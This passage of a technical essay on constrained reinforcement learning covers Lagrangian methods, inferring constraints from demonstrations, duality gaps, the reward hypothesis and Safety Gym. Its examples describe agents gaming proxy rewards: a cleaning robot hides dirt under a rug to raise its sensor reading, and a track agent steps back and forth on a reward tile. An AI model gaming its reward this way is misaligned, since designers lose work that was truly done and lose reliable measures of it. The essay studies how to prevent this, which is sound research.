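The identity also gives a guarantee. If something prevents the cost total from ever exceeding a number $K$, then

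$$\text{true total} \ge \text{proxy total} - K.$$

This holds in every episode, whereas the limit in a CMDP applies to an average. With $K = 1$, for example, a robot that raises the sensor reading by 3 must have disposed of at least 2 units. The bound doesn't guarantee any cleaning, because a robot that never moves has a proxy total of 0 and satisfies it.

Osei suggests a hard cap that ends the episode or blocks actions once $K$ gaming events have occurred, but did not train a robot under one. Ending the episode can break the bound if the robot is already carrying dirt when it covers its $K$th unit. The episode then ends with $K$ covered units and one undelivered unit, so the proxy total exceeds the true total by $K + 1$. To avoid this, the cap has to count carried dirt as a cost until it reaches the bin.

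### What the penalty contributed

Osei checked the identity on both trained robots. For the one trained with the penalty, the totals were $3 = 2 + 1$. It never covered anything, so the remaining cost of 1 must come from a unit it picked up and never delivered. (The fourth unit stayed on the floor.) Osei describes this policy as free of both concealment and abandonment, but the undelivered unit counts as abandonment.

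For the baseline, Osei reports $2 = 0 + 2$, which doesn't fit the final reading of 23, because the reading started at 20 and would have risen by 3. If 23 is correct, the cost was 3, the baseline robot must also have been carrying a third unit at the end, and the identity still holds.

The training setup may have made abandonment hard to remove. The discount factor was 0.95, so a fine of 2 that arrives 14 steps after a pickup is worth only about 0.98 at the time of the pickup, slightly less than the 1 that the pickup earns. Delivering the dirt is still best, but carrying it for the rest of the episode is better than leaving it on the floor. The network's input also omits the step number, so the robot's behavior can't depend on how soon the episode will end. Osei instead attributes the unfinished work to the robot's tendency to move back and forth near the edges of the grid.

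A larger problem is that the two robots differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. It also learned from 20 demonstration episodes in which a hand-written policy carried dirt to the bin, and these made up half of every training batch. The demonstrations seem to have mattered a good deal. In an earlier version, the robot's own experience gradually overwrote them in memory, and its true reward fell back towards the baseline's.

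So the penalty may have been necessary, but it probably wasn't sufficient. Isolating the penalty's effect would require at least one more robot, with the demonstrations and the 800 episodes but $\lambda = 0$, which Osei doesn't report. The comparison also uses only one final run per robot, on a single layout.

### Does writing the cost require knowing the true objective?

Osei stresses that the robot never receives the true reward during training, as in real deployments where the true objective can't be measured. But the identity can be rearranged:

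$$\text{true total} = \text{proxy total} - \text{cost total}.$$

Subtracting this cost from the rise in the sensor reading gives the true reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the training reward adds up to the same quantity, apart from shaping and discounting. A designer who can compute the cost might as well have counted disposals from the start. The guarantee is possible because the cost measures the gap exactly, but for the same reason the constraint adds no information about the objective.

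A cruder cost is more useful as a test of the idea. Suppose the designer knows only that the rug is a problem, and counts covers. The robot can end the episode with at most one undelivered unit, so

$$\text{true total} \ge \text{proxy total} - \text{covers} - 1.$$

This bound is nearly as strong as Osei's, and it requires only one prohibition and one fact about the robot's capacity. The designer never has to measure disposal. However, the bound holds only if the robot has no other way to fool the sensor. It would fail if the robot could also push dirt behind furniture and the designer hadn't thought of that.

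Whether constraints help in practice therefore depends on how much people can specify without specifying everything. They may be able to name the events they want to limit or demonstrate acceptable behaviour.

### Rules written as frequencies

Roy and colleagues, whose failed search for penalty sizes was described earlier, did this work at the research lab of Ubisoft, a video game company. They intended their frequency limits for people who design game characters, but no game designers took part in the experiments, and the researchers wrote the rules themselves.

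The agent had to reach a goal in a small arena under five rules. Three were the marker, lava and energy rules from the penalty search. The two new rules allowed it to be off the ground at most 40% of the time and above a speed limit at most 1% of the time. Each rule requires a way to detect one event, but not a formula for how a good game character behaves.

When any one of these rules applied alone, the primal-dual method found a policy that obeyed it and still reached the goal. When all five applied at once, the agent obeyed them but failed at the task completely, having settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a rule. A cleaning robot that never moves is a similar solution, since it incurs no cost but collects no dirt.

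Part of the explanation lies in how Roy and colleagues set the Lagrange multipliers. Ordinary multipliers can grow without limit while a rule stays broken. In one test, they imposed an impossible rule, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. With ordinary multipliers, the growing penalty destabilised learning and performance collapsed. They therefore made the weights share a fixed total:

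$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k,$$

where training adjusts a number $z_k$ for each rule, $a_0$ is a constant, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on the main reward. This kept learning stable. But when several rules are broken at once, they take up nearly all of the weight, and almost nothing is left for the task.

To fix this, they added another constraint, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of this rate, the multiplier on the success constraint grows, and the algorithm weights the main reward by the larger of that multiplier and $\lambda_0$. With this constraint, the agent learned to reach the goal while obeying all five rules. The method also worked on a much larger map with four rules and a required success rate of 80%, after up to 50 million training steps.

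These experiments support the claim that people can limit unwanted events without knowing how large a penalty to assign them. They are weaker evidence that constraints can replace a measure of the true objective, because the successful version needed a direct test of whether the agent had done its job. Such a test is easy to write for a game where the job is to reach a marked tile.

### Learning the rule from one good lap

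Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can help when nobody can name the event in advance but someone can do the task properly. It infers from demonstrations which constraints the demonstrator was obeying. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) tried it on a case of reward hacking that closely resembles the boat race.

An agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise along a rectangular track on an 11×11 grid. It gets a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers intend it to go round clockwise. An agent trained only on the reward instead steps back and forth at one of these tiles, collecting 3 every second step, and earns more than an expert who goes round as intended.

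The inference assumes that the expert prefers high-reward behaviour, but only among the behaviours that the constraints allow. If $\tau$ is a complete run, $r(\tau)$ its total reward and $C$ the set of forbidden state-action pairs, the model gives the run a probability of

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C} \quad \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

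Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the expert pursues reward, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all runs that avoid $C$. The method looks for the $C$ that makes the observed runs most probable. $C$ can't include anything the expert did, because the probability would then be zero. Forbidding anything else removes terms from $Z_C$ and so raises the probability, and it raises it most when the removed runs have high reward. The inferred constraints therefore tend to rule out high-reward behaviour that the expert didn't show.

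Suppose only three runs are possible: a clockwise lap and an anticlockwise lap, each with $e^{\beta r} = 1$, and stepping back and forth, with $e^{\beta r} = 8$. The expert drives clockwise. With no constraint, the model gives the clockwise lap a probability of 1/10. Forbidding the back-and-forth run raises this to 1/2, and forbidding the anticlockwise lap as well raises it to 1. The evidence for the second ban is much weaker, since an anticlockwise lap earns no more than a clockwise one. On its own, the method would forbid everything the expert happened not to do, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours forbidding as little as possible.

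Real problems have too many runs to list. Anwar and colleagues instead train a network $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones, and alternate between two steps:

1. Train a policy with the primal-dual method, using the known reward, a cost based on $1 - \zeta$ and a limit close to zero.
2. Adjust $\zeta$ upwards on the pairs in the expert's runs and downwards on the pairs in the new policy's runs.

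If the policy still steps back and forth, the second adjustment raises the cost of those moves. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel out.

On the track, the method learned from a single expert run of 200 steps. Anwar and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds and report, using curves but no table, that the agents matched the expert's performance. A simpler method adapted from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, did equally well. The experiment therefore shows that one demonstration can remove this exploit, but not that inferring a constraint works better than copying.

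The difference appeared when they transferred constraints between robots. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of part of its environment, then applied it to a robot with a different body and a different reward, and to the original robot with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from their method let both new agents perform like experts. The constraints from the imitation method also prevented violations, but they were so restrictive that the agents earned less reward than agents trained to ignore the constraints.

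Someone still has to know what a proper lap looks like to drive one, but that is a weaker requirement than being able to write the objective as a function, and Osei's demonstrations already met it. The demonstrating policy vacuums dirt even though covering it would raise the sensor reading faster. Covering collects the same proxy reward sooner, so its discounted return is higher than the demonstrator's. This difference would give an inference method a reason to forbid covering, without anyone having to write a cost for the rug. Osei used the demonstrations only as training data.

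### What learned constraints capture

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) bases a newer method on the claim that any behaviour that earns more than an optimal expert's must break a constraint. This claim is closely related to the one proved for the delivery car.

Their algorithm generates such behaviours without requiring a robot to do anything unsafe. It first learns from the expert's data how actions change the state. It then perturbs short stretches of the expert's actions and predicts the resulting states and reward, including an estimate of the reward after each stretch ends. If the total exceeds the expert's, the algorithm treats the predicted states as evidence of a violation and trains the constraint network to mark them as forbidden. A second part of the training objective pushes the network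 towards constraints under which the expert's actions are optimal.

In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with their constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's. ICSDICE had used 200,000 extra steps of data from policies that might break the rules. The learned constraints were still imperfect, and on one task with a four-legged robot, the policy violated the true constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps.

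The argument assumes that the expert is optimal. If the expert takes a needlessly long route, the algorithm may forbid the shorter one, and so treat a harmless improvement as an exploit. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the expert to be exactly optimal, and use higher predicted reward only as an approximate test.

The main version of their method also requires a known reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. A driver who avoids a bridge may be obeying a rule or may simply dislike the bridge. For this reason, researchers usually fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations. A more recent method, in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), doesn't assume a fully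 known reward. It sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences, then learns reward weights for each group and constraints that all the groups share.

Another option is to learn a correction to the reward, instead of a constraint, so that the expert's behaviour earns the most. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth take roughly this approach in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and show that for a broad class of constraints the problem reduces to ordinary reward learning. Their method matches or beats explicit constraint inference on simulated robots, according to *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a summary of the work. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a reward correction takes less data to learn than a constraint, but may fail to keep the agent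 safe in a new environment. The delivery car's fine of 50 had the same weakness, since it stopped working when the pay per trip rose.

Learned constraints don't always transfer well either. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, learning from safe demonstrations recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is generally larger than the set of failure states. A safe driver avoids both hitting a tree and approaching it so fast that a collision is unavoidable, so the demonstrations can't show which of the two is forbidden. The learned region also depends on the car. In simulations with about 200 demonstrations, a car that could turn and change speed quickly produced a forbidden region close to the obstacle itself, while a less agile car produced a larger one. An agile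 car that uses the constraint learned from the less agile one will avoid places where it could have driven safely.

For the cleaning robot, the corresponding mistake is to pick up dirt with too few steps left to reach the bin. A constraint learned from careful demonstrations could forbid such late pickups if its input included the step number. But a faster robot with the same constraint would leave some dirt on the floor even though it had time to deliver it.

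## Two small decision problems that no fixed penalty solves

A designer who has a cost function still needs a way to enforce it, such as a fixed penalty or the primal-dual method. Two problems small enough to solve by hand show that enforcement can fail even when the cost function is exactly right and the designer knows the best possible value of $\lambda$.

### One choice between two states

Szepesvári describes the first problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts on the left or on the right. From the left it can stay or move right, and from the right it can only stay. Every move earns an ordinary reward and a second reward, and the second has to average at least 0. (Reversing the sign of the second reward would turn it into a cost with a limit of 0.)

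| Move | Reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0, so only the first move counts. Szepesvári leaves the chance of starting on the left open; suppose it is 0.75. If the agent stays on the left with probability $p$, its return $J_r$ and its average second reward $J_2$ are

$$J_r = 1 - 0.75\,p, \qquad J_2 = 0.75\,p - 0.5.$$

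The constraint $J_2 \ge 0$ requires $p \ge 2/3$. The return falls as $p$ rises, so the best feasible policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays and earns 0.25. The loss from ruling out randomness can be larger. If the chance of starting on the left is 0.51, the best feasible policy earns 0.98 and the deterministic one earns 0.49, which is the lowest return any policy can get.

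Now suppose the designer drops the constraint and adds the second reward to the first with a weight $\lambda$. The penalised return is

$$J_r + \lambda J_2 = 1 - 0.5\,\lambda + 0.75\,(\lambda - 1)\,p,$$

so the best choice of $p$ depends only on whether $\lambda$ is above or below 1.

| $\lambda$ | Policy with the highest penalised return | $J_r$ | $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move right | 1 | −0.5 |
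| Exactly 1 | Every policy ties | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 |
| Above 1 | Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a multiplier below 1, the agent breaks the constraint. Above 1, it is needlessly cautious and gives up half the return it could have had. At exactly 1, the correct multiplier, the policy the designer wants has the highest penalised return, 0.5, but so does the policy that always moves right, which violates the constraint. Even a perfect optimiser may therefore return the violating policy, and its training score would be the same.

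The earlier examples have the same property. At the delivery car's break-even fine of about 40.8, every mixture of careful and reckless days nets the same amount. At the road's break-even penalty of 4/9 per bad year, the agency does equally well however often it resurfaces.

Other changes to the reward don't help either. A randomised policy is optimal only if every action it uses is optimal, because otherwise shifting probability to a better action would raise the return. Any reward on states and actions that makes $p = 2/3$ optimal therefore also makes always moving right optimal.

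### Two regions to watch

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that lasts more than a single step and looks more like a robot's task. An agent moves among three states, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it has to go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or go back to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$ and at least a third in $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. These shares are undiscounted long-run averages.

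The solution is to toss a fair coin in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, and it can't spend more in $R_0$ because the two requirements use up the other two thirds.

Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour with a weighted reward of 1 per step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$.

- If both weights are below 1, $R_0$ pays best, and the agent is there every other step, which is as often as the moves allow. $R_1$ and $R_2$ share the other half of the time, so at least one of them gets a quarter or less.
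- If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and above $\lambda_2$, the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays there forever. The same goes for $R_2$ with the weights reversed.
- If the weights are equal and above 1, the agent settles in one of the two regions and never returns to $R_0$.
- If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent neglects the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every state pays the same and every policy ties.

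The right behaviour has the highest score only in the last case, where staying in $R_1$ forever scores just as high. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that one of the tied policies is optimal, but call this a tautology that gives no information about how to find it. They also stress that the task is not contrived. The same failure occurs for any requirement between a quarter and a half of the time in each region, not just a third, because the only candidate weights are still 1 and 1 and everything ties again.

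### What a zero duality gap leaves out

A well-known theorem about the duality gap seems to contradict these results. For a given $\lambda$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest penalised return that any policy can reach. A feasible policy's penalised return is never below its plain return, because the $\lambda$ term adds either a bonus or nothing when a policy meets the limit. So $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best feasible return, and the lowest value of $g$ is the tightest such bound. The duality gap is the difference between this tightest bound and the best feasible return. In the two-state problem, $g$ falls from 1 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$ and then rises again. The tightest bound is therefore 0.5, which equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. In the monitoring problem, the tightest bound is $1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, which also equals the best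 feasible return.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this holds for all CMDPs with bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). They also showed that the duality gap stays small when the policy is a neural network, if the network can approximate every policy closely.

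The proof relies on occupancy measures. Given the best policies for two different limits, some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between theirs. Because return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, that policy earns the average of the two returns and stays within the average of the two limits. The curve of best achievable return against the limit therefore never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. A curve of this shape has a straight line that touches it at the chosen limit and lies on or above it everywhere else. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the slope of that line, and the gap is zero because the line touches the curve.

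However, the line can touch the curve in many places at once. In the two-state problem, the best return for a required level $v$ of the second reward is $0.5 - v$ for every $v$ between −0.5 and 0.25. This curve is a straight line, so the line with the right slope touches all of it, and every policy ties. In any finite CMDP with one limit, the curve consists of straight pieces that meet at corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A suitable fixed penalty can single out the right trade-off if the limit falls on a corner, but there is no reason to expect that of a limit chosen for safety. When the limit falls between two corners, the correct $\lambda$ makes both ends of the piece tie, and one end breaks the limit.

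Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that, in general, every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised return at the best $\lambda$, but other policies may maximise it too. If only one policy maximises it, a learner can recover the constrained optimum from $\lambda$. If only randomised policies are optimal for the constrained problem, other maximisers always exist, because an unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

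The literature doesn't always distinguish the value from the policy. Paternain and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their results established the convergence of primal-dual algorithms to the optimal solution. Two years later the same four researchers, with Calvo-Fullana as first author, wrote that such methods do not in general converge to optimal policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, from 2026, still states that the Lagrangian approach is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with infinite data because CMDPs have a zero duality gap. It cites the 2019 theorem, which doesn't support that conclusion. The paper's method also picks the action with the highest penalised value, apart from some random exploration, so at a fixed $\lambda$ it could not learn to stay on the left two thirds of the time. The convergence claim is in the background material,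 and the paper's navigation experiments don't depend on it.

The zero gap depends on allowing randomised policies. If only deterministic policies are allowed in the two-state problem, the bound is still 0.5 but the best feasible return is 0.25, so the gap is 0.25. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another exception, where the designer doesn't know the exact transition probabilities and wants a policy that works across a range of them. The gap in its example is positive and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

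### Cycling, and the guarantee for the average

A primal-dual method adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, but in the highway agency's problem the adjustments don't settle on the right policy. The run left off at $\lambda \approx 0.415$. That is below the break-even value of 4/9 (about 0.444), so never resurfacing is the best policy again, $J_c$ jumps back to 7.5, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.640. For the next six updates the agency resurfaces at every opportunity while $\lambda$ drifts down to 0.433, and then it stops resurfacing again. From here on the run repeats every 15 updates, with never resurfacing as the best policy in 2 of them and always resurfacing in the other 13. A smaller step size would keep $\lambda$ closer to 4/9, but the policy would still jump from one extreme to the other.

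Averaged over those 15 updates, the cost is exactly 3 and the spending is exactly 2, the same as for the optimal policy, which resurfaces with probability 2/3. But no update produces that policy. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual guarantee for primal-dual methods is also about an average over updates. It covers a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it. With enough updates, the mixture comes as close as desired to the best return and to meeting every limit.

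But the limit holds only on average over the draw. In the road example, 2 draws in 15 produce a policy that never resurfaces the road and has two and a half times the permitted cost. An agency with thousands of stretches of road might accept that, though the people who live along the neglected ones might not. A single robot could draw a policy that badly violates the limit. A mixture also requires storing every policy from training, which takes a lot of memory when each one is a large neural network. Lu and colleagues write that, in practice, people deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee.

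Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 runs of ten steps each. The probability of staying in $R_1$ kept switching between extremes, and the agent met its requirements only on average over time. The policy also responded slowly to changes in the multiplier $\lambda_1$. In one cycle, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 at around run 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until around run 390,000. Meanwhile, $\lambda_1$ kept rising, which made the temporary violations larger. Researchers have seen similar oscillations when training simulated robots.

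Part of the problem may be which variable moves faster. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the reward favors the second action, but the agent must take the first at least half the time. When the policy changed quickly and $\lambda$ slowly, the probability of the first action kept swinging between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ changed quickly and the policy slowly, the probability settled at 1/2. In his simulations, only the slow variable converged. A fast multiplier responds to each small departure from the limit before the policy has moved far.

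Yet Szepesvári found that almost every CMDP paper that used two speeds had made $\lambda$ the slow one, including an early algorithm by Vivek Borkar whose accompanying text suggests that the policy converges. A slow $\lambda$ is attractive partly because researchers can reuse any existing algorithm for unconstrained problems in the fast policy step. Szepesvári's own arrangement converged slowly, still oscillating on the way, and he had not seen a complete proof that it works.

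### Methods that produce the right behaviour

The linear programme over occupancy measures avoids the difficulty because it treats the limit as a constraint rather than replacing it with a penalty. In the two-state problem, the optimal shares are 0.5 for staying on the left, 0.25 for moving right and 0.25 for staying on the right. The required probability of staying when on the left is therefore 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. For problems that need a learning algorithm instead, most remedies work by breaking the ties.

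**Rewarding randomness.** Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, weighted by a number $\tau$. For each $\lambda$ there is then only one best policy. Their simplest test has two actions. The first earns a reward of 1, and the agent must take the second at least 70% of the time. Without the bonus, every policy ties at $\lambda = 1$, and a standard primal-dual method oscillates. With it, the best probability of the second action is

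$$\pi_2 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $\lambda$ passes 1. Their method, which also restrains the multiplier, converges on this problem. The formula shows that the right price still has to be very accurate. At $\tau = 0.01$, the value they used, $\lambda = 1.0085$ gives the required 0.7, but $\lambda = 1$ gives only 0.5.

Guarantees for the final policy, known as last-iterate guarantees, are fairly recent. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that some earlier methods had only asymptotic guarantees, which describe the limit of infinitely many updates but not how many updates it takes to get close. Lu and colleagues prove that their method reaches an error of $\epsilon$ within roughly $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates if it starts from a good policy. By that bound, halving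 the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Their theory covers small problems where the policy is a table of probabilities and somewhat larger ones with a simple parametric policy, but not deep neural networks. Last-iterate guarantees also matter for language models, because developers release one final model.

**Penalising the square of the violation.** The same team's augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic term, with a coefficient $\beta$, to the ordinary Lagrangian. In the two-state problem at $\lambda = 1$, and with $\beta$ no larger than 4, their formula reduces to

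$$0.5 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,J_2^2.$$

This expression breaks the tie. It is highest when $J_2 = 0$, which happens when the policy stays with probability 2/3, while the policy that always moves right scores $0.5 - \beta/8$. It can do what no ordinary reward can because the square applies to the policy's average, not to individual moves, so the value of a move depends on what the policy does the rest of the time. The drawback is that each policy step has to solve a harder optimisation problem, which becomes numerically delicate when $\beta$ is very large.

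**Putting the multiplier in the state.** Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't try to stop the switching. They make it part of how the agent operates. During training, their algorithm draws many values of $\lambda$ and trains a single policy that takes both the state and $\lambda$ as input and maximises the penalised reward for whichever $\lambda$ it receives. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. Once the agent is in use, it proceeds as follows:

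1. Start with every multiplier at 0.
2. Follow the trained policy at the current multipliers for a fixed number of steps.
3. Update each multiplier with the price step of the primal-dual method, using the rewards from those steps.
4. Go back to step 2, for as long as the agent operates.

In the monitoring problem, $\lambda_1$ then tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the time it must spend in $R_1$. When the shortfall is large enough, the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays until it has made up some of it. The optimal policy needs no memory but has to choose actions at random, whereas this agent uses memory to decide when to switch.

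Their theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement, rewards are bounded, and each batch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. Under these conditions, the agent's actual long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. Its expected long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier update and $B$ bounds how far a reward can be from its required level. A smaller step size tightens this bound but makes the multipliers adjust more slowly.

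The theorem does not guarantee that any individual policy produced during the updates is close to optimal, so it does not justify stopping the updates, freezing $\lambda$ and deploying the result. It also does not limit how long the averages can take to reach their required values. In a test on a continuous 10×10 area, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs, but each run lasted 200,000 steps.

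### Ruling out randomness

People who have to justify an agent's decisions may find it easier to defend an agent that acts on a record of debts than one that chooses at random. If they rule out both randomness and memory, they have to check whether any deterministic policy is feasible, which is the NP-hard problem mentioned earlier. Szepesvári's short proof that it is hard, based on work by Eugene Feinberg, turns a classic hard puzzle into a CMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a tour that visits each of its $N$ junctions exactly once and returns to the start.

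Let the junctions be states and the streets be actions, and give a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves the starting junction. A deterministic policy that returns there every $m$ steps collects $1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma^m)$, and one that never returns collects 1. Now require the total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ by setting both an upper and a lower limit at that value. A deterministic policy can meet both limits only by returning every $N$ steps, which means following the tour, so checking whether such a policy exists solves the puzzle. Feasibility is easy to check for randomised policies, but the check doesn't reveal whether a tour exists, because a randomised policy may be able to reach the same total by mixing shorter and longer loops.

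If a finite discounted CMDP with $n$ limits has a feasible policy, it also has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states, according to a result in Altman's book that Szepesvári cites. With one limit, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

### Can a single reward express any goal?

Much of reinforcement learning assumes Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the hypothesis started the research programme behind many of the field's best-known results, but argues that it excludes goals whose values people can't compare or measure on a common scale. Constrained goals are a different kind of exception, because collisions and pay are easy to measure and the difficulty comes from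 the limit.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. They prove that a reward on individual steps can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Constrained goals can violate two of them, independence and continuity. Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

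The delivery car's designer prefers careful driving to reckless driving, because reckless driving breaks the limit of 0.1 collisions a day. Suppose each option is instead used on only 10% of days, with careful driving on the rest. The careful option still means careful driving every day and earns 40. The reckless option now earns 42 with 0.059 collisions a day, which is within the limit, so the designer's preference reverses.

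Continuity fails because the designer's preferences jump at the limit. The designer prefers the mixture with about 18% reckless days to always driving carefully, and prefers always driving carefully to always driving recklessly. Continuity requires some blend of the mixture and always driving recklessly to be exactly as good as always driving carefully. But the mixture is already at the limit, so adding any more reckless driving makes it infeasible and worse than always driving carefully.

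Some goals that no reward can express become expressible once the agent's state contains more information. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, shows that some tasks have no suitable reward on states and actions, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task has one. In one of its examples, any policy that takes different actions in two particular states is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple extension of the state fixes this case. Extending the state would not fix the delivery car problem, because even a reward that depends on the car's entire history has an expected total that is linear in mixtures, and so could not reproduce the reversal.

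One response is that the axioms define rational preferences and constrained goals violate them, so such goals do not refute the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues stay close to this view, observing that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) disagree in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that living things have to keep many quantities within lethal limits, so a goal such as gathering food within a budget of risk is ordinary, and that no single reward can represent it. Their argument works for a budget of expected risk but is weaker for the lethal limits themselves, since a single reward can represent death as a state in which the animal earns nothing more.

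How much a designer loses by using a single reward depends on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate note that if the goal is one deterministic policy, some reward always makes that policy optimal. They also report a 2022 result by Miura that CMDPs can express strictly more goals than rewards can when each goal is a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the related result that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

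Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints of this kind. He still thinks researchers should prioritize problems with a single reward, partly because a constrained learner can reuse gradient-based methods developed for them, as long as it keeps adjusting the multipliers while it learns.

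## Robots in Safety Gym: Lagrangian methods in practice

Researchers can't work out by hand the best feasible policy for a robot controlled by a neural network, so they compare algorithms on shared benchmarks. Ray and colleagues released the best-known one, Safety Gym, in November 2019. Researchers still test new algorithms on its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

### Eighteen tasks with a separate cost

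Safety Gym simulates three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three motors each. There are three kinds of task: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each robot does each kind of task at two difficulty levels, the second with more dangers, for a total of 18 constrained tasks.

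The reward measures only progress on the task. The cost is 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a moving object, and 0 otherwise. The danger zones don't physically obstruct the robot, so the quickest route often runs through them. Because the simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, the robot can't memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a feasible policy may be unsafe on up to 2.5% of steps on average.

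They trained each algorithm on each task with three random seeds and recorded three metrics:

- the average return per episode;
- the average cost per episode;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the number of steps.

The cost rate measures the harm a robot does while learning. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a run whose cost swings widely has the same cost rate as a steady run with the same average.

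### How PPO-Lagrangian updates a policy

PPO-Lagrangian combines the primal-dual method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm for training neural-network policies. In the version that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel describe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), each update goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
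2. Average the episode costs to estimate $J_c$, and adjust $\lambda$ with the usual price step.
3. Estimate the reward advantage $A_r$ and the cost advantage $A_c$ of each recorded action, and combine them into $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$. The division keeps a large $\lambda$ from causing excessively large updates.
4. Adjust the network so that actions with a positive $A$ become more likely and actions with a negative $A$ become less likely.

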